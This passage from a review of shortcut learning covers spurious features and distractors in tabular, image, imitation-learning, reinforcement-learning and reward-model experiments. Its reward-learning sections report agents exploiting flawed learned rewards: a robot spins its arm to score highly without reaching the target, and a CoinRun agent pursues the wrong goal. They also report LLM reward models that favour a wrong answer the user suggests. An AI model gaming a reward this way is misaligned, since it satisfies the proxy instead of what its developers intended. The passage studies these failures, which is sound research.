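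Rotating the four physical features halved the boosted trees' best score. When the data also included three noise columns, the trees trained on rotated features did no better than chance. Rotation lowered the network's score by only about 2, and the network still scored above chance with the noise columns. The small loss from rotation may come from training with Adam, which breaks exact rotation invariance, or from variation between runs.

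The same weakness appeared without artificial noise. Another simulated particle leaves a different pattern of debris, and two of the four physical features carry very little information about it. On that particle, the network did essentially no better than chance, while boosted trees did modestly better.

### Networks pretrained on many tables

Since 2022, researchers have developed networks that do not need training on each new table. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) trained one such network, TabPFN, once on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table with some labelled rows, it predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. Noise columns in the new table therefore cannot corrupt the weights, but the network still has to infer from the labelled rows which columns matter, as networks had to do with the attributes in each PGM puzzle.

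The first version of TabPFN handled noise columns poorly. When its developers, Hollmann and colleagues, added shuffled copies of existing columns, the performance of both TabPFN and a plain network fell more than that of LightGBM, a boosted-tree program. Rotating the data, which mixes the columns together, lowered TabPFN's performance only slightly, so TabPFN gained little from having the original columns kept separate. The developers also pointed out that they had not designed its artificial training tables to include many uninformative columns.

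*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced version 2 of TabPFN, with new training tables and a new network structure. The researchers generated about 100 million artificial tables for training, some with columns unrelated to the answer. Version 2 represents each cell separately, whereas version 1 represented each row as a single unit. The researchers found that version 2 was very robust to added columns of shuffled values, unlike a plain neural network.

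Later tests had similar results. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) gave TabPFN artificial tables with 1,500 rows and two informative columns, and raised the total number of columns from 4 to 512. TabPFN's ability to rank positive examples above negative ones stayed high throughout. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that adding noise columns to 49 real classification datasets lowered TabPFN's average score from 0.854 to 0.845 and XGBoost's from 0.828 to 0.821. TabPFN lost about as much as XGBoost and still scored higher.

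Trees may even be more vulnerable than neural networks when a table has many columns and few rows. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report on a newer version of TabPFN, attributes TabPFN models' good results on such data partly to tree-based methods' tendency to overfit chance combinations of columns. This explanation is an interpretation of results on wide datasets and does not come from an experiment that added noise columns.

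Some pretrained models are not robust to noise columns. In *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested several pretrained models on 42 real datasets and on artificial ones in which five known columns determine the answer. They added as many as seven noise columns for every original column, so a table with 10 columns could grow to 80. The next table shows the median fall in R² (the share of the variation in the answer that a model explains) at the highest noise level.

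| Model | Artificial datasets | Real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| TabDPT v1.2 | 0.0370 | 0.0713 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.0008 | 0.0014 |

Two newer models, TabICL v2 and TabPFN v3, also stayed close to their original scores. To check whether the models were using the noise, the researchers shuffled the values of one noise column among the test rows and measured how much the predictions changed. On the real datasets, the typical change was more than 8.5 times as large for TabDPT as for TabPFN v2. Newer releases of TabDPT were less sensitive to noise than older ones, but all were still much more sensitive than TabPFN v2.

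### Why representing each cell separately helps

Like the first TabPFN, TabDPT represents each row as a single unit, but its training data also differs from that of TabPFN v2. To isolate the effect of structure, Zhao and colleagues trained small row-based and cell-based networks on the same artificial tasks. In each task, the answer was a weighted sum of some columns plus random error. The number of relevant columns ranged from one to all.

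The best possible predictor for these tasks starts from the average, over the labelled rows, of each column's value times the answer. The same averages determined the weights in the one-step calculation for distractors. The predictor shrinks all the averages by the same factor and, if only some columns matter, also multiplies each one by the probability that its column is relevant, given the whole table.

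An invented example shows the difference this makes. Suppose one of 20 columns is relevant, there are 100 rows, and the random error has a standard deviation of 1.5, as in the experiment. The average is 0.6 for the relevant column and 0.15, a typical chance value, for each of the others. Zhao and colleagues' formulas then give these weights.

| Method | Weight on the relevant column | Weight on each noise column | Typical combined effect of the noise |
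|---|---|---|---|
| Same shrinkage for every column | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Shrinkage by probability of relevance | 0.58 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |

With equal shrinkage, the 19 stray weights together affect a prediction about as much as the relevant column does. Shrinking each weight according to the probability that its column is relevant nearly eliminates the stray weights. Zhao and colleagues prove that a method cannot match the best predictor on such tasks if its predictions are weighted sums of the known answers, with weights that do not depend on those answers. A simplified one-layer row-based network predicts this way. Deeper row-based networks are not limited to such sums, so the theorem does not show that they must fail.

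When only one column was relevant, the cell-based network came much closer to the best predictor than the other network did. The difference in their errors, relative to the size of the best prediction, was about 0.34 with 10 columns and 0.63 with 20. The difference almost disappeared when every column was relevant. This is strong evidence that structure affects how well a network ignores distractors, and that the effect can grow with the number of distractors. But the tasks were simple, with uncorrelated columns and linear relationships, and the networks differed in depth and amount of computation, though they had similar numbers of weights.

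TabPFN v2 was not suited to tables with more than about 500 columns. *TabPFN-Wide* (Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues, 2025) kept the model's basic structure but continued its training on artificial tables widened to as many as 8,000 columns. The resulting model handled more than 30,000 columns and was more robust to noise, so the weakness on wide tables came at least partly from the training tables rather than the network's structure.

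### What independent noise columns leave untested

Most of these experiments vary only the number of distractors, and every row within a table has the same number. The noise often has mean 0 and variance 1, and many models rescale their inputs. For example, TabPFN v2 rescales every column, so multiplying a noise column by ten would not change its predictions. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the mean and variance of distractor values affect learning.

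The added columns are also usually independent of the label, so they correlate with it only by chance. A model that ignores hundreds of noise columns may still rely on a spurious feature, because a spurious feature predicts the label in the training data.

Cherepanova and colleagues point out that purely random columns are uncommon in real tables and relatively easy for feature-selection methods to discard. They therefore also added noisy copies of real columns and products of pairs of columns, which those methods more often ranked as important. These columns are more realistic, but they can contain information about the answer that still holds in the test data.

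In a test closer to the problem of spurious features, Hu and Ghelichi replaced up to 128 of the noise columns with transformed versions of the two informative ones. TabPFN's performance did not fall, but some of its attention moved to the transformed columns, and sometimes an informative column was no longer among the two that received the most attention. Predictions that depended on a transformed column could fail if that column later lost its link with the label, but the experiment did not test this.

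## Experiments that plant spurious features in images

Researchers plant spurious features in images to test whether a network will rely on them, which experiments with noise columns do not show. They decide how often the feature agrees with the label during training, then break this correlation in the test images and measure how much accuracy falls.

*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) applied this design to chest X-rays. The researchers gave each of five labels its own symbol. They stamped about 81% of the training images with the symbols of the labels that applied and about 9% with the symbols of the labels that did not, and left about 10% unstamped. In one test set, each symbol appeared on every image to which its label applied, and in another, on every image to which its label did not apply. A network that relies on the symbols does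 very well on the first set and very badly on the second.

Other experiments randomise the planted feature at test time instead of reversing it. In a two-class task, a network that uses only the planted feature scores about 0% after a reversal but 50% after randomisation, so accuracies from the two designs are not directly comparable.

### A digit joined to a photograph

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues made images by placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph. Images in one class showed a 0 above a car, and images in the other showed a 1 above a truck. The digit or the photograph alone is enough to tell the classes apart, and the digit represents a spurious feature that is simpler than the true pattern.

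They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images, then shuffled either the digits or the photographs among the test images. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks to guessing, although every photograph still matched its label. Shuffling the photographs had no effect on accuracy and almost none on the networks' confidence. The photographs were learnable, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify them without the digits. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) used a version with ten digits and ten kinds of photograph, and the network again relied mainly on the digits.

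In a second experiment, the simple feature was also the less reliable one. Each input was a list of 50 numbers. A single threshold on the first number gave the right class at most 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 numbers determined the class perfectly, but this took six thresholds, with the class alternating between them. Small networks scored about 95% on test data and fell to 50% when Shah and colleagues shuffled the first number. Without that number in the data, the same networks reached 100%. Adding a predictive feature therefore lowered their accuracy by about 5 points, even on data from the same source as the training data, where a shortcut usually does no visible harm. An extensive search over training settings did not prevent the loss.

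Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found a way to make a network use the photograph. A standard decomposition splits each layer's weight matrix into components ordered by strength. Yunis trained a small four-layer network on the digit-and-photograph task, recorded the three strongest components of each layer, then retrained the network from new random weights while blocking their directions. Each further round blocked three more per layer.

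In the first round, the two strongest components of the first layer detected digits. Replacing each test digit with one from the other class led to an error rate of nearly 100%, while replacing the photographs had no effect. In late rounds, replacing the photographs led to an error rate above 70%, so the network had come to depend on them. Its error on ordinary validation images also rose, because blocking had removed much of the useful signal from the digits.

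This result qualifies Shah and colleagues' finding without contradicting it. The network could have used the information in the photograph, but ordinary training left it unused. Yunis also trained a simple classifier to tell cars from trucks from only the activity of the networks' middle layers. It scored 65.1% on networks from early rounds and 69.3% on networks from late rounds, where guessing gives 50%. The early figure suggests that some information about the photograph passes through a network even when its answers do not depend on the photograph, although the classifier was large enough to have done some of the learning itself.

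Blocking did not work on larger image networks. On a related task, a group of networks trained with blocking scored 30.4%, against 29.8% for a group whose members differed only in their random starting weights. Yunis suspects that the larger networks relearned the same features in a rearranged form that the method did not recognise.

### What makes one feature win over another

Digits differ from photographs in many ways, so the experiment does not show which difference matters. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) used more controlled images, each showing an object with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Hermann and Lampinen made two of these properties predict the label perfectly and trained two kinds of network. They then tested how accurately a simple classifier could recover each property from the networks' upper layers.

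Colour was easier to recover than shape, and shape easier than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks with random weights. Testing an untrained network, which takes little compute, can therefore help predict which of two equally reliable features training will favour. In some layers, the less favoured property became harder to recover than before training, even though it predicted every label.

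They also trained networks on images in which only one property was related to the label, so the other two were distractors. Training made the distractors harder to recover, but a simple classifier could still recover them well above chance. Networks can evidently learn a task without discarding everything irrelevant to it.

Hermann and Lampinen switched from images to 32-bit strings to compare how a feature's ease and reliability affect a network's reliance on it. One half of each string contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum could detect, and the other half contained a hard feature based on XOR. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time.

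When two features are both imperfect, a classifier can reasonably use both, because together they predict the label better than either alone. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* therefore measures bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut feature minus the reliance of the best possible classifier. In one test, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape indicated the label. When both colours were right 90% of the time, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's area, which ranged up to five times that of the square. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network favoured it even when its colour was less reliable than the square's.

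A possible reason is that, in the logistic model of a spurious feature, a feature's early effect on the output is proportional to the square of its scale. Each copy of a value adds its own contribution, so a value repeated across four pixels has the same effect as a single pixel with twice the scale. Large objects and backgrounds therefore have an advantage at the start of training, even if they are no more reliable than small ones. In separate tests on lists of numbers, the bias was also stronger in networks with more layers.

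Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, varied four properties one at a time. They started with ten features: three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. Each class was a pair of features that always appeared together, such as a blue circle and a plus sign. After training, they showed the network new pairs made of one feature from each of two classes and counted how often each feature determined the answer.

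- **Size.** Features that covered more pixels won more often. When the researchers exchanged the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the order of preference reversed.
- **Variation.** The more the blue circle's hue varied from image to image, the less the network preferred it.
- **Overlap.** As the blue circle's colour moved towards that of the green circle, the network's preference for both fell.
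- **Reliability.** The network preferred the blue circle less when it was missing from more of its class's images.

Random variation in hue makes a spurious feature harder to recognise, and therefore less useful to the network as a shortcut. This is consistent with the one-step calculation for distractors, in which greater variance did more harm, because a distractor with widely varying values pushes the output strongly at random.

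Wolff and Wolff found no general preference for colour, shape or texture when they controlled for size. But size does not fully explain Hermann and Lampinen's ranking, because colour was much easier to recover than texture even though both covered the same object in their images. Wolff and Wolff also used ten features, which is a small sample for concluding that the type of feature makes no difference.

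### Waterbirds

The images in these tests are simple drawings. Waterbirds, a widely used test, comes closer to real photographs. Each image shows a bird cut from one collection of photographs and pasted onto a background from another. The researchers control how often birds and backgrounds match, and they put most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* kept the bird 99% reliable as a predictor of the label and varied the reliability of the background. As the background became more reliable, accuracy rose on images where the bird and background agreed and dropped sharply where they conflicted. The best possible classifier's accuracy would have changed far less, because the bird alone was almost enough to predict the label. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and turning the background grey all made the background harder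 to use, and each improved accuracy on the conflicting images. Changes to the background also affected networks that had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, although this training reduced the problem.

A similar test on photographs of celebrities showed the same pattern. The network had to predict whether people had rated a face attractive, and smiling was the second feature. The researchers chose which photographs to include but pasted nothing into them, so the effect does not depend on the artificial edges around a pasted bird.

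### Whether larger networks do worse

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that a larger network can learn the true pattern less often, even though it can represent more complicated rules. They trained models of different sizes on Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the label is blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. They gave the minority groups extra weight in training so that every group counted equally. They repeated the test on artificial data. The table gives the error on the worst group.

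| Data | Best smaller model | Models large enough to fit all the training data |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |
| Artificial data | 28.5% | about 55% |

Average error fell with model size in all three cases, so someone who checked only the average would have chosen the larger model. The large models classified every minority example correctly in training but failed on new ones, which suggests they had memorised the training examples.

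Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of examples that a model has to memorise. In their artificial data, 300 of the 3,000 training examples belong to minority groups. The best rule based on the noisy true features is right about 84% of the time, so it gets about 480 training examples wrong. A rule based on the much clearer spurious features gets only the 300 minority examples wrong. A model large enough to memorise the exceptions to either rule therefore has fewer to memorise if it uses the spurious features. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions, and the extra weight on the minority examples gives the spurious rule a high training loss.

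If the explanation is right, the harm from larger models should depend on the data, and it did. Larger models did better on the worst group when the minority and majority groups were equal in size. They also stopped doing harm when the spurious features were noisy enough compared with the true ones. Replacing the spurious features with pure noise removed the harm too, so distractors alone did not cause it.

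Later studies changed the training method and found different effects of network size. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) gave no extra weight to minority groups. When they trained networks from random weights, size made no difference to performance on the worst group. Networks first trained on other images improved with size on Waterbirds, and increasing the number of layers from 18 to 152 cut worst-group error by about 18%. On CelebA, size made little difference.

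These results are consistent with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that size mattered little without the extra weight because worst-group error was high for every model. The extra weight helped the small models and helped the large ones much less. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) further trained networks that had already been trained on other data. Larger networks generally did better on the worst group, but only with a suitable method of balancing the classes. Waterbirds has more than three landbirds for every waterbird, and a poor balancing method can cancel the benefit of size.

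The effect of network size on shortcuts therefore varies. The evidence that greater size does harm comes from models that could memorise a reweighted minority of examples and were either trained from random weights or used fixed features from another network. Greater size helped in networks whose earlier training may already have made the true pattern easy to use.

### Several spurious features at once

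Most of these experiments plant a single spurious feature, but real photographs can contain many. In the UrbanCars test, both the background and a second object in the picture predict the type of car. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses how a classifier combines such features.

The analysis amounts to a voting model in which a classifier adds up one weighted vote per feature, and the features err independently of one another. If a feature indicates the correct label in a fraction *u* of the training examples, the best weight for its vote is ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)). The classifier is right when the votes for the correct label outweigh those against it. Two misleading features may therefore outvote the true one together even when each is too weak to do so alone.

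Suppressing a spurious feature can then lower accuracy for some groups, an effect that Li and colleagues reported in 2023 and named after the game Whac-a-Mole. In the invented example below, the true feature is right 90% of the time, the background 95% and the second object 85%, which gives votes of about 2.2, 2.9 and 1.7. Each entry is the total vote for the correct label on an image where the true feature is right, and a negative total means an error.

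| Misleading features in the image | Nothing suppressed | Object suppressed | Background suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Object only | 3.4 | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| Background only | 1.0 | **−0.7** | 3.9 |
| Both | **−2.5** | **−0.7** | 0.5 |

Suppressing the object makes the classifier fail whenever the background is misleading, because the object no longer helps the true feature outweigh the background. The worst total still improves, from −2.5 to −0.7. Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as a developer suppresses more spurious features, although accuracy on some groups can. Suppressing only the background makes the classifier correct on every group, because the true feature outweighs the object. The most efficient approach is to suppress spurious features from strongest to weakest, stopping once the true feature outweighs the rest combined.

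A loss of accuracy does not by itself show that a network relies more on the remaining feature, although researchers often describe the Whac-a-Mole effect that way. In the table, accuracy falls while the background's vote stays at 2.9. Reliance may still grow in a real network, because if suppressing one feature leaves more training error, gradient descent can reduce that error by strengthening the others.

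Alavi tested the theory on photographs of cats and dogs with four planted features: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each feature agreed with the label 95% of the time. As the theory predicts, suppressing more of the features lowered accuracy in some groups but did not lower worst-group accuracy. In simulations of the linear model, 98% of the predicted losses occurred when the chosen features were randomised in every training example, but only 35% occurred when they were randomised in half the examples, because the partly suppressed features kept some of their weight.

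*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that when a dataset contains more than one shortcut, its measure of availability can miss one that the network learns later than another. Finding one spurious feature in a dataset therefore gives little assurance that it is the only one.

### How people compare

People usually identify solid objects by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. The best-known evidence for this comes from pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Wolff and Wolff noticed that the texture covers the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it.

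Wolff and Wolff retested one ImageNet network on altered versions of the test pictures. With the original pictures, 21.4% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture matched the shape. Removing the texture outside the object raised this share to 66.3%, and shrinking the object to half its size as well raised it to 87.7%. Much of the apparent difference between networks and people may therefore come from the test pictures. They did not test people on the altered pictures, so the size of the remaining difference is unknown.

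People have recognised objects all their lives, so teaching them a new task allows a closer comparison with neural networks than testing their object recognition. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023), 91 people learned to sort photographs into two categories over 120 trials. In one version, the rule was whether the object was metallic. No photograph appeared twice, so participants had to find the relevant property while everything else in the pictures varied, which resembles learning among distractors. However, because the task had no planted feature that predicted the category at first and later failed, it does not show whether people would learn the same shortcuts as networks.

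Geirhos and colleagues compare shortcut learning to the way speakers reduce effort, for example by saying "plane" instead of "airplane". What is easy for a speaker depends on anatomy and earlier experience with language, and what is easy for a network depends on its structure and earlier training. A car may be as easy to recognise as a digit for an adult who has seen thousands of cars, but not for a network with random weights. Networks with earlier training would be a fairer comparison with adults, and they were less sensitive to the background in the Waterbirds tests.

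### From strong planted features to weak natural ones

Planted features are usually reliable and easy to detect, and many appear in the same place in every image. The digit that Shah and colleagues planted predicted the class without exception. They only conjecture that their findings extend to other datasets. Natural spurious features are often weaker and more variable, and Wolff and Wolff's results suggest that networks would prefer such features less.

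One of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments varied how strongly a spurious feature, colour, was linked to the label. Shape predicted the label perfectly, while colour matched it with a probability ranging from 10%, which meant no link, to 90%. At most of these levels, training made colour harder to recover from the network by about the same amount. Colour became slightly easier to recover than in an untrained network only at 90%. A moderate correlation therefore did little to make the network represent the spurious feature when another feature predicted the label perfectly. The experiment measured what the network represented rather than what it used, and the true pattern in a natural task is rarely as clear as shape was here.

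Weak features could still do harm in large numbers. In the voting model, a feature that is right 60% of the time has a vote of only 0.4, against 2.9 for a true feature that is right 95% of the time. Eight such weak features can outvote the true one if they all mislead at once. When they err independently, this happens in about one training example in 1,500. If each became right only 40% of the time but the errors stayed independent, it would still happen in only about one image in 60. A change of camera or location that makes all eight mislead at once on most images is more dangerous, because the classifier would then fail on those images. Experiments that plant one strong feature cannot detect this failure, and Alavi's four planted features were all strong.

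## Experiments with agents and learned rewards

In the image experiments, researchers deliberately broke the link between a spurious feature and the label. An *agent*, a system that chooses one action after another, can break such a link itself, because its actions affect what it observes next. Mislabeling one photograph does not make a classifier more likely to mislabel the next, but an agent's mistake can take it into a situation that never occurred in training, where the spurious feature no longer predicts the right action and further mistakes become more likely.

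### Imitating an expert

One way to train an agent is to record an expert and train a network to predict each of the expert's actions from what the expert observed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates how this can fail with two imaginary networks that learn to drive. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. The first network can predict the recorded braking well with the rule "brake if the light is on", but this rule fails when the network drives, because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake.

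Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes ten times for 20 frames each time, and the light follows the brake by one frame. The rule "brake when the light is on" matches the driver on 98% of frames. The only evidence against it is the other 20 frames, which are the first frame of each braking period and the first frame after it. A car that follows the rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

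In many tasks the expert's previous action is a spurious feature like the brake light, because experts often repeat what they have just done. To measure its effect, de Haan and colleagues trained networks on two simple control tasks and three Atari games, giving some networks the previous action as an extra input. In the control tasks, the comparison networks received random noise instead, so both groups had the same number of inputs and the experiment compared a spurious feature with a distractor.

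All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Networks given noise as the extra input approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In the game Pong, networks given the previous action predicted the expert's moves better than the comparison networks but played worse.

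The researchers then searched for the subset of inputs that worked best when the network chose the actions. In both control tasks, the search excluded the previous action and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of attempts, which is good evidence that this input caused the harm.

The evidence from driving is less direct. de Haan and colleagues report results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in a realistic video game. A network that also received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that did not. When the two networks drove, however, the one with past positions covered only 54% of the distance the other did and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other, although the collision counts varied widely. Past positions reveal past actions, so copying those actions is a likely explanation, but these results do not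 show which information the network used.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread among imitators that see past observations. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same general symptom, low error on recorded data followed by poor performance in use.

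### Rewards learned from preferences

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries out actions, and training strengthens those that lead to a higher numerical reward. Some goals are hard to write down as a formula. Developers can instead ask people which of two attempts is better, train a *reward model* to predict their answers, and train the agent on the reward model's scores. If *r*(A) is the total score for attempt A, the predicted probability that a person prefers attempt B is

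e^*r*(B) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)).

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this method on simulated robots whose true reward was known. The researchers used the true reward to generate the preferences, so the main experiment contained no human error. The attempts came from a skilled agent that took between 0% and 100% of its actions at random. Pairing up the 324 training attempts gave 52,326 training pairs, and 60 further attempts gave 1,770 test pairs. The researchers then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

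| Task | Test pairs judged correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The last column shows that the tasks were not too hard for the agents. Reinforcement learning also found behaviour with a high learned reward. In all three tasks, the agent trained on the learned reward scored higher on it than the more successful agent did, with scores of 45.0 and 3.4 in the reaching task.

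The robot in the reaching task folded its arm and spun. In the training data, states in which the arm moved fast were slightly more likely to have a high reward, so the reward model gave angular velocity a small positive weight. The weight had little effect while velocities stayed in their usual range, but spinning made the velocity so large that, even with a small weight, it added more to the score than reaching the target would have.

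Test accuracy did not reveal the fault because the test attempts came from the same process as the training attempts and did not include this fast spinning. Many test pairs may also have been easy to judge. If each of the six levels of randomness contributed equally, about 85% of the pairs compared attempts with different levels, and a reward model could judge many of these by recognising random movement. With noisy preferences, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than one trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy.

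The reaching task has 13 inputs, of which eight do not affect the true reward. Tien and colleagues call these distractors, although angular velocity is strictly a weak spurious feature. Using 7,140 training pairs, they removed these inputs step by step and found that the agent's performance declined almost linearly with the number left in. Removing them raised validation and test accuracy only slightly.

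An agent seeking reward can make the effects of small weights add up instead of partly cancelling. In the cow and camel example, the random pushes of a hundred distractors, at 0.05 each, typically added up to about 0.5. An agent that could control all hundred would make every push positive, for a total of 5, so the total would grow in proportion to the number of distractors instead of its square root. This might contribute to the near-linear decline, but the robot cannot control all eight inputs freely. For example, the target's coordinates do not depend on the robot's movements. The sines and cosines of the robot's joint angles stay between −1 and 1, whereas its angular velocity can vary much more.

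Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading input was relevant to the task. In most training attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, rather than a smaller distance. A spoon behind the person's head has a negative difference, so it scored better than one at the mouth. More data raised success in the feeding task from 5.7% with 780 pairs to 60.3% with the full set, but in the reaching task only from 4.0% to 10.0%.

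The scratching task still failed after the researchers removed the irrelevant inputs. Performance improved greatly when they added an input showing whether the robot had just made a proper scratch, which depends on position, movement and force together. The task seems to have been difficult because the true pattern was complex. A simulated running robot was a partial exception to the general failure. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs, and with enough data the learned reward was roughly right.

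### The wrong goal from a correct reward

An agent can also learn a shortcut when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring it.

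Tien and colleagues' agents scored highly on a faulty reward model. The CoinRun agent scored poorly even though its reward was correct, so a developer who inspected only the reward would find no fault. The agent still avoided obstacles skillfully in the new levels, but it went to the wrong place.

Success rates can hide this fault, because an agent that runs to the end of each level will hit many coins on the way. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, against 55.5% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better because it avoided obstacles better, since it ran past coins without turning back.

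Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the fault. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, it kept heading for the top right corner until the researchers spread the cheese over a fairly large region.

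In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the result reflects the network's inductive bias. It agrees with the image experiments in which networks represented colour more readily than shape.

A spurious goal can also be a useful step towards the real one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it for opening chests, which required keys. When it was then placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half were useless.

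Two parts of the same agent can learn different shortcuts. The CoinRun agent had an *actor*, which chose its moves, and a *critic*, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall where levels end, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases. Someone who examined only the critic would therefore have mispredicted the agent's behavior.

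### Distractors in models of the environment

Some agents learn a *world model*, a network that predicts how their surroundings will change, and then practise on its predictions. DreamerV3, a widely used example, compresses each image into an internal state and trains partly by reconstructing the image from that state. Because the reconstruction includes every pixel, a large irrelevant background can affect training more than a small object the agent needs to track.

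In *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with images of a single object. The agent's actions changed the object's shape, size and colour in a fixed order. The researchers trained a small classifier to read the shape from DreamerV3's internal state, first when the system had just received an image and again after it had predicted 15 steps ahead without further images. Random guessing would identify the shape correctly 25% of the time.

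| Irrelevant variation | Shape recovered from the current image | Shape recovered after 15 predicted steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random position | 99.9% | 67.6% |
| Random position and random video frames | 69.4% | 29.0% |
| Random position and continuous video | 78.0% | 27.0% |

Randomising only the object's position hardly affected what DreamerV3 stored about the current image, but it made the system's predictions of shape much less accurate. The object moved to a new random place at every step, so training could not make its position predictable, yet DreamerV3 still recorded the position precisely. The loss of accuracy varied by feature. With random positions and random video frames, colour was still 99.7% recoverable after 15 steps and size 87.5%.

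In one variant, the object moved predictably in front of one of 20 backgrounds. A classifier could identify the background from DreamerV3's state 82% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. Together with the loss of shape, this suggests that irrelevant details displaced relevant ones. The researchers' own system, StarWM, avoided this loss, keeping shape at least 99.5% recoverable in all these conditions. It predicts only the parts of the image that respond to the agent's actions or stay consistent over time.

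Distracting backgrounds also lowered the scores of agents that controlled simulated bodies. DreamerV3's average score on a walking task fell from 954 on a plain background to 517 with random video frames behind the walker and 327 with continuous video, even though training with continuous video lasted three times as long. Continuous video lowered scores more than random frames did on four of the six tasks. This may be because continuous video is partly predictable, so a network that trains by prediction keeps learning to predict it.

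Filtering out what seems irrelevant can also remove information the agent needs. In a task where an arm had to reach a fixed target with continuous video playing in the background, StarWM scored 391, while DreamerV3 scored 881. The target does not respond to the agent's actions, and StarWM had no other reliable way to separate it from the background. When Zhang and colleagues also trained the filter to predict reward, StarWM's score rose to 789.

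### Reward models for language models

Developers train many chatbots with the method that Tien and colleagues tested on robots. A reward model learns to score written answers from comparisons between them, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score higher. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for spurious features in five publicly available reward models, most of them close to the best of their kind.

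The reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure". In another test, limited to questions on which a reward model had given the correct answer the highest score, the user's message suggested a wrong answer, and the reward models favored that answer in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases. The order of the answer options also mattered, with deviations of 2% to 28% across positions.

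The effect of length differed between models. The researchers compared incorrect answers to school mathematics problems with correct answers that were either about 170 words long or padded to about 480. The oldest reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models did worse with the padded answers. Their developers had selected training data to remove a preference for length, and this seems to have created the opposite bias. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that standard reward models gave lower scores to longer mathematical answers. A model designed to separate relevant from irrelevant features gave nearly the same average score at every length.

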